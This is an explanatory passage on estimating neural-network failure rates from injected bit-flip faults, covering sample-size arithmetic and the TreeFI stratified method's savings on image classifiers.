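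By the same arithmetic, measuring a 5% rate in a language model to within one percentage point at 95% confidence would take about 1,825 counted cases per layer, or 51,000 for 28 layers. That is ten times the number of faults that Chai and colleagues injected into each model. At 30 seconds per injection, it would take about 18 days for one model, and longer if many faults were masked.

Choosing the faults more carefully can further reduce the number of injections. In ResNet-20, no fault in the lowest 20 bits of a weight changed a prediction, so more than 60% of the injections in a uniform sample land on bits that do no harm. *TreeFI*, the method of Bires and colleagues, also takes into account the value each flip would corrupt. For every layer and bit position, it divides the values into ranges in which a flip causes a similar change. It then injects more faults into ranges whose values occur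 often and whose outcomes are hard to predict. To get the layer's overall rate, it weights each range's result by how often values in that range occur.

Suppose flipping a certain bit never causes a failure in 90% of a layer's values but causes one half the time in the other 10%. The overall failure rate is 5%. If the researchers already know that the first group is safe, they can put all their injections into the second group and multiply the measured rate by 0.1. This gives the same precision as sampling the whole layer at random, with one nineteenth of the injections. In practice, they don't know for certain that the first group is safe, so they have to test some of its values too.

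For activation faults in DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, *TreeFI* needed 34,816 injections to reach a one-point margin of error at 99% confidence, while an earlier statistical method needed 1,664,695. The full *TreeFI* test took 6 hours and 42 minutes, while the earlier method took more than 111 hours for the first three layers alone. Bires and colleagues also compared *TreeFI* with an exhaustive test of a much smaller network, ResNet8, and its average errors stayed within the one-point target. They have tested it only on image classifiers that use 32-bit floating-point numbers, so its savings for language models in 16-bit formats are still unknown.
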